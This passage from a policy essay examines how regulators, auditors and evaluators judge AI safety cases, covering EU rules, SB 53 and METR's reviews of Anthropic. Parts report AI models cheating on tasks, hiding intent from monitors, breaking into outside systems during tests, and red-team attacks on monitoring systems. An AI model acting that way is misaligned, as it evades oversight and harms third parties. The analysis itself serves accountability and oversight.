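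Feakins and colleagues criticize AI researchers for using the term "safety case" without adopting much of the practice. In established industries, engineers build the case from the start of development until the system goes out of use. Published cases for advanced AI mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. Their usual argument is that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions its designers made long before its bird-strike tests. If AI developers drop the techniques that other industries rely on, they can't cite those industries' experience as a reason to trust the result.

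This criticism is largely right about a case that begins after training, because by then the developer has fewer ways to remove a hazard by design. It applies less to OpenAI's guidelines, which cover training. Feakins and colleagues also think the tests AI researchers have developed could form an important part of a fuller case.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that his complaint applies to "paper safety", where a company writes the document to approve a decision it has already made. A company under pressure to release a model has a reason to do this, so whether the reply holds depends on who checks the case and whether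 they can stop the release.

The evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is also thin, as Leveson pointed out. Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the 1992 regulations. But it had only one in the 21 years between the start of North Sea gas production in 1967 and 1988. If the underlying rate had stayed at one in 21 years, the chance of 34 years without another would be

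e^(−34/21) ≈ 20%,

so the record could easily be luck. Companies also changed their equipment and management after Piper Alpha, and nobody can separate the effect of the safety cases from the effect of those changes.

Other approaches also have impressive records. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it started SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies submarines only if objective evidence shows they meet set technical requirements. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. Luck can't plausibly explain that, although submarine design and training also improved. The record suggests that strict requirements and evidence can work well, but it doesn't support the safety case format in particular.

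Buhl and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to produce safety cases, support research on them, and consider using them to judge compliance with future rules. This order is sensible because some of the research would be fairly cheap. For example, researchers could plant flaws in the design and test records of several systems, then give the records to experienced reviewers, half of whom would also get a safety case. If the reviewers with the safety cases found fewer flaws, Leveson's worry would have much stronger support.

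## How do regulators judge the justification?

Regulators may also receive a safety case that a company wrote for its own managers. What they do with it depends on the law. The EU checks high-risk AI systems against a list of requirements. The authorities that approve driverless cars and medical software read the maker's argument and can reject it. California and New York let companies release AI models without permission, but require them to publish their safety plans and punish them for false statements.

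### Who checks a high-risk system

A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets a law's requirements before it goes on sale. The EU AI Act requires one for every high-risk system. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams or sorts job applications, and the safety components of surgical robots. For most uses listed in the Act, the provider does the assessment itself.

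| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, exams, credit, critical infrastructure and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever that product's law requires |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management, technical file and design process against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to read the file before the system goes on sale, although the authorities can ask for it later. EU lawmakers limited outside checks partly because professional certifiers had little experience of AI. As a result, the person who chose the cheapest safeguard may also decide whether it was good enough.

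The outside assessor, called a notified body, is usually a testing company that a national authority has approved. It reads the technical file, can ask for more tests or run its own, and can inspect the training data and the model if it needs to. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

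The sprayer's maker may need a notified body under a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires one for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this covers a camera network that stops learning before the machine leaves the factory. A maker that relies on the laser scanner to stop the sprayer has a better argument that the rule doesn't apply, which would mean less certification work.

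### The standards that haven't arrived

The Act's requirements are broad. Article 9(5), for instance, requires residual risk to be acceptable but doesn't specify how to decide whether it is. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write them, reviews the results, and cites the ones it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows a cited standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

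In May 2023, the Commission asked for the AI standards to be ready by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development, including the one on risk management, which matters most for choosing safeguards. A quality management standard can help the sprayer's maker decide who should sign off a test report, but not how much drift into a stream is acceptable.

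This delay was one reason for postponing the rules themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27. The law firm Cuatrecasas sets out the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and education, now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

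Systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider therefore has some reason to launch in November 2027 and then avoid improving its product.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only delayed the problem. Her main complaint is that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, which a later date doesn't change. She is right that the delay alone solves nothing, because it helps only if the standards arrive in time for companies to use them. So far there has been one standard in 41 months.

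People also disagree about who should write the standards. The experts sit on a joint committee of two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. *Bias baked in*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2025), found the standards bodies' work on AI heavily skewed towards the tech industry. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, because it wanted the committee's agendas, minutes and membership made public.

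The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity driven by the market and by consensus, and that it can't interfere with the technical content as long as the result fits the law. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Yet when the campaigners asked which organisations the experts worked for, the Commission said it held no documents showing this.

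The Ombudsman addressed this point in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026. Finished harmonised standards are part of EU law, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. The court did not decide whether that interest extends to the meetings where experts write them. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission on November 27 to make the writing process more transparent.

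The request seems justified, because a standard on risk management can't be purely technical. The committee has to decide what counts as acceptable evidence of safety, and readers should be able to find out whether its members work for companies that will have to produce that evidence. Publishing the minutes might make members more guarded and slow down a process that is already late, but publishing the list of members and their employers would have few such drawbacks.

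### Approving an argument for a driverless car

When a product is too new for a complete list of requirements, the regulator can ask the maker to argue that it is safe. Vehicle approval combines listed requirements with a safety argument.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. Part of it is a fixed test. If another car cuts in at a lower speed, the system must avoid a collision as long as the time left before impact is more than

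*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the sprayer's stopping distance formula divided by speed, with braking at 6 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.35 seconds. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The rule doesn't require the system to avoid a car that cuts in closer than that.

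A test like this is easy to check, but nobody could write one for every situation on the road. The regulation therefore also requires the manufacturer to explain its safety concept, and the authority audits the explanation.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles rely much more heavily on the manufacturer's argument. The manufacturer submits its hazard analysis, the scenarios it considered, its own acceptance criteria and its test results. Assessors audit how the company manages safety, compare its simulations with physical tests, and run their own trials on a track and on the road. They can reject the application, and an approval covers operation only within the limits the manufacturer has justified. After approval, the manufacturer must report on how the vehicles perform. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving that takes a similar approach,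 with a safety case, an audit, tests and reporting in service.

The EU rules suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative limit, though manufacturers may justify another measure. At 25 mph, the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles equals 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, so the suggested limit is nearly three times as strict. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that it met the limit, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed. No manufacturer has that much experience before approval, so assessors need the skill to judge whether the simulations and shorter trials make the claim believable.

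Regulators also need honest information from the manufacturer to judge a justification. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and had at first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this account of the video, but later admitted sending a false report about the crash to the federal road safety regulator and paid a $500,000 fine.

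The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, does not approve cars in advance. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. California's permits are therefore the main way officials can refuse a driverless car before it carries passengers in the state.

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

An approval applies to the version that the assessors saw, but software changes over time. Since the end of 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a plan for future changes when they submit a medical device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

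In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 93% of strokes. The protocol would specify where the new images come from, who labels them, how many scans the test uses, and what happens to a version that fails. If a new version finds 475 of 500 strokes, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 93%.

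Reviewers have to check a plan for loopholes as well as check its numbers. Suppose the protocol allowed each version to find up to two percentage points fewer strokes than the one before. A program that started out finding 95% of strokes could fall to 75% after ten updates without breaking the rule. A sound plan would compare every version with a fixed minimum. It would also replace the test scans from time to time, because a manufacturer that keeps using the same 500 will gradually tune its program to them.

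The FDA expects planned changes to be specific and to keep the device within its intended use. A plan to "improve performance using new data" would be too vague, and a plan to start detecting tumours would make the device a different product. These requirements suit a program with one task and a measurable error rate. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, because its developer often can't predict which abilities the next version will have.

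### California's promises and penalties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models but doesn't require anyone to approve those models. The largest companies have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. In their analysis of the bill, California Assembly staff describe these as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They note that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with the risks.

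The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the other main duties in *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). A large developer must publish its risk assessments for a model and say whether outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must send the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own framework.

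SB 53's penalties are small for companies of this size. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to 10% of a model's computing costs for a first violation. SB 53 requires no audits, allows 15 days for incident reports, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million, 100 times SB 53's cap.

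New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

These laws make a company keep promises that it writes itself, so a cautious lawyer will want the promises to be vague. A developer that publishes a commitment to cut every outside network connection during hacking tests breaks the law if it forgets one, but almost no lapse would violate a commitment to "appropriate isolation measures". What the company had said in its framework would also determine whether a lapse like Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on its contractors' platforms counted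 as a violation.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, the main choices California still has to make include how detailed these frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

The report defends SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence legislators need. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. The law requires companies to disclose what they do and gives the state some power to check. The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

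Checking is the weak part of the process. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that inspired the law, as saying that transparency alone is insufficient. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A developer is unlikely to be fined even $1 million for a false claim that nobody can check.

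California has started to fill the gap. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that one new law creates state-approved auditors and another sets up a register of them from 2029, but neither obliges a developer to use an approved auditor. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations from November 18 that go further. Under these, the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and use, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. If legislators adopt all the recommendations, California will have largely moved from enforcing companies' promises to judging their safeguards directly.

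### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and ask for corrections. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

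Developers can use the European code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the AI Office can still find that a developer who followed the code did not comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline and the Act's wording, only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, although CSET wrote in 2025 that following the code does too. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

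The first big test may come soon. The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) describes EU plans for formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. During tests earlier in the year, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October and says only that it is assessing their replies.

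The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, which makes a legal case harder. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, but much less sense when a model breaks into somebody else's computers, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model has been released. But a court has to apply the text as it stands, so the Commission may find it easier to argue that the companies' risk management for their released models was inadequate and to use the incidents as evidence.

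Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, raises a different problem: the AI Office judges developers largely by the developers' own definitions. For example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused a dangerous task in OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success at the task, assuming the model could have done it otherwise.

How a tester counts refusals can determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a model completes 35 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 35. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 54% if the tester leaves them out, and 35% if they count as failures. With a threshold of 60%, only the first method would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI chose that cautious method, but a company that chose another could also present it as a technical detail.

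In another of Martino Lena's examples, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway, and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurement could not settle whether that was acceptable, because somebody has to decide how much loss of monitoring is too much. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such decisions and require them to explain their decision at each one. Officials could then compare companies and see which were unusual.

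The objection is stronger for judgements about acceptable risk than for measurements. The AI Office can run its own tests and count refusals however it likes, but it has no official risk limit to compare the results with, because the code lets developers choose their own acceptance criteria. Martino Lena's list would not settle which criteria to use, but it would still be useful because it would show officials choices they may currently overlook.

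The Commission has begun to explain some of what the code requires. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study it published in October, interprets the duty to say who in a company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides independent assurance, and it includes a detailed checklist. This should help a developer that has never thought about these roles. But a company can quickly name someone for each role, and an official would learn more by asking whether any of those people has ever delayed a release.

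### Access by agreement

No US federal law requires a developer to justify a general-purpose model before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

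The description seems fair for any company that has seen a rival lose its best products for more than two weeks. A formal licence would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what officials look for or whether they apply the same test to every company.

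Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to judge AI models, having built the simulated networks that showed how good the latest ones are at hacking, but it can test a model only if the developer agrees. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Legal powers would solve only part of the problem, because an inspector with full access to a model would still need to know what result would be bad enough to stop it. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs, puts missing definitions of acceptable harm at the top of its list of gaps.

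### Expertise, speed and box-ticking

These regulators might treat the same weakness very differently. Someone can press the sprayer's release button without seeing a worker at the far end of the boom. An assessor with a checklist would confirm that the button exists and that the circuit tests are in the file. An assessor who has to be persuaded might stand at the button and ask what is at the other end of the boom. Under a disclosure law, the maker would publish its restart procedure, and officials would probably first hear of the problem after an accident.

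| | Checking requirements | Approving an argument | Requiring disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the expertise must be | With whoever writes the standards | With the regulator's own assessors | With the company, and with outsiders who can check it |
| Speed | Slow to write, quick to apply | Slow for each product, but adaptable | Quick to introduce, but often acts after harm |
| How it turns into box-ticking | A complete file replaces a safe product | A polished document hides an untested assumption | Promises become too vague to break |

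Persuading an assessor is the best of these tests when the assessor is good, but good assessors are scarce. As a small example, one contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Companies can usually pay more than regulators, so when a law depends on expert judgement, most of the experts may end up working for the companies.

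Checklists need fewer experts and treat companies more equally, so they work well for brakes and wiring, but they work badly for products that change faster than the list. Legislators can pass disclosure laws more quickly, but improving those laws isn't always quicker. Moses points out that a new California law ordinarily takes effect the following January, unless legislators use a faster route such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

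A regulator can combine the methods. The UN rule for lane-keeping, for example, uses a fixed test for cars that cut in and an audit for everything else. For the sprayer, officials could set a maximum stopping distance, require an argument for how the machine restarts, and require the manufacturer to report every time the machine moves off with somebody in front of the boom. Experts would need to review only the argument about restarting.

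## How do independent auditors and evaluators judge it?

A regulator that can't hire enough experts can still learn from outsiders who examine a company's safeguards. This work covers four activities that support very different conclusions, though people call nearly all of it auditing.

| Activity | What the outsider examines | The most it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a management system | Policies, records and staff | The company has procedures for managing risk and follows them |
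| Testing a safeguard | The safeguard itself | Testers with a given skill and amount of time did or did not defeat it |
| Reviewing a written argument | The safety case and its evidence | The conclusion follows, if the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Assessing a company from the inside | Internal data, systems and staff | The evidence is accurate and complete, as far as the company lets the assessor look |

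ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the main international standard for AI management systems. A company that wants a certificate has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems, and a certification body checks that it does so. The standard sets no maximum risk, so the sprayer's maker could follow the process carefully and earn a certificate even if a manager accepted a dangerous machine.

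Anthropic announced this certificate in January 2025, four months before the eleven-month gap in its biological classifiers began. Certifying a management system doesn't involve testing every safeguard on every platform, so the certifier didn't necessarily make a mistake. But a customer who took the certificate as evidence that the classifiers were running would have been wrong.

Tests give narrower and firmer results. The nonprofit METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent and also found new ones. These tests prove that the vulnerabilities existed, but they don't show how many others remain or how much harm a misaligned model could have done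 through the ones they found.

### Five reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's written arguments about risk five times between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed every time that the risk was low, but became more critical of the evidence.

| Review | What METR saw beyond the public report | Anthropic's control over publication | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Review under a confidentiality agreement; no changes | Risk is low |
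| March 2026 | Five redacted passages, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; one minor point reworded | Very low but not negligible, partly because weeks of public use had gone well |
| May 2026 | Details of a staff survey and internal monitoring | Veto and redaction; nothing redacted | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence is inadequate |
| October 20, 2026 | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction; nothing redacted | Low, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited |
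| November 5, 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data, plus staff interviews | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Low, but an early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment depended on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its intent. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

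This correction is good evidence that reviews can be useful. It also shows how much the review depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate itself. METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished the review.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model had cheated in more than 10% of runs in METR's own trials on long software tasks.

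METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of 10%. If Anthropic monitors a random 10% of sessions and a model misbehaves in 20 sessions, there is an 88% chance that at least one of those 20 is monitored. If the model misbehaves in only one session, the chance is 10%. Low coverage can therefore be adequate for finding repeated misbehavior but is very weak against a rare, serious act.

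### The right answer with the wrong evidence

The May review concerned automated research, which could advance AI development or other dangerous research faster than people can manage the risks. Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

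Five participants initially gave higher estimates. Anthropic followed up with those five, which could have pressured them to lower their estimates, although METR (2026) had no reason to think the pressure was strong. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no.

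METR had another reason to distrust the survey. In its own 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. People who use a model every day can evidently be badly wrong about how much it helps them.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR published one review of the original text and another that allowed for the corrections it expected, and it advised people to read the first. This is good practice, because otherwise a company can fix its mistakes before publication and leave no sign that it made them.

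By October, the objections were more serious. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement that the risk is low might therefore not extend to a more capable model.

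The same review is the clearest case of unpublished evidence lowering an evaluator's assessment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, the redacted passages had made little difference to METR's conclusions. Someone who read only the public reports couldn't have known in which case the missing material mattered.

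### Seeing more and publishing less

METR's two November publications came from a much deeper investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The linked assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

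That estimate is rough. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The growth in Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark suggested 1.9, but including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, a doubling of the pace would mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, depending on how one divides the credit.

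Inside access also exposed a difference in wording between Anthropic's public and private reports. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording wasn't false, since the company's central estimate was just below two, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

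But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because a description of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same, but Anthropic could also give that reason for removing something embarrassing. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what was removed.

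### Vetoes, money and friends

A company's power to veto publication can weaken a review even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator may soften a criticism to get the review published. If the company does block a review, outsiders may never hear about it. METR said in March that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions, with no general veto. METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had a similar weakness because any company could withdraw partway through, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains.

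Anthropic has since loosened its control. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), it announced that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people at the outside evaluator METR employee-level access"). They can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should have expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

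There is good evidence from another industry that payment affects what auditors report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some factories to a system in which auditors were chosen at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

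METR avoids the most obvious version of this problem. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no pay from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR still depends on companies for access. Anthropic decides which evaluators to let in, whereas in Gujarat the researchers assigned auditors to factories.

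*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw.

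The point about authority seems right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR also can't stop Anthropic from acting on bad reasoning. Still, the answer "No" goes too far, because METR can check that reasoning, and it has got Anthropic to correct its reports and told the public that the company's evidence was inadequate.

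Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information. A developer that shares secrets with evaluators should include those evaluators in its threat model.

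### Levels of assurance

Accountants use two standard terms to say how thoroughly they have checked something. Limited assurance means they found nothing to suggest that the accounts are wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more work and lets them state positively that the accounts are fair.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes something similar for AI. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's 2025 review belongs near the bottom of such a scale because it relied heavily on Anthropic's own answers. The November assessment was more thorough, but Anthropic still supplied most of the data.

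A label like this would help a buyer of the sprayer, who might otherwise assume that "independently reviewed" means somebody had tested the machine. It works less well when the claim is vague. An auditor can verify that a sprayer stops within 3.15 metres on a stated slope, but it is much harder to say what would verify that "the risk is low".

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR considers AI companies' current claims too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants outside investigators to spend more of their time producing new evidence, and to publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions and tell which evaluators are competent. Companies could also learn in detail how their rivals handle the same problem.

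Cotra's argument is persuasive as long as auditors have no agreed methods to apply. METR's November assessment shows how hard the argument is to act on, because the best evidence was also the evidence that Anthropic least wanted its rivals to have.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026, citing a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

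The disagreement partly concerns METR. According to the Associated Press, Korbak described being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share a document that the rules forbid sharing, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge the two accounts. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring on October 22, so the cooperation between them remained publicly visible, although the testing may have finished before the dismissals.

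Whoever is right, an employee who doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed will probably say less. This also makes an absence of complaints harder to interpret. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any whistleblowing had occurred in connection with its risk report. According to METR, Anthropic answered that nobody had reported a relevant breach of the company's safety policy. That answer is reassuring only if people feel safe making reports. Companies could help by giving staff and evaluators the same written list of what they may discuss.

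### How often reviewers get it right

The most direct test of reviewers is to plant flaws in a safety argument and count how many they find. Good trials of this kind are hard to find, but medicine has some that use research papers. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) gave 607 *British Medical Journal* reviewers papers with nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, and training helped only slightly. METR's staff spend much longer on a review and can ask the company questions, so they may do considerably better. But they have to find flaws that nobody planted, so there is no list to show what they missed.

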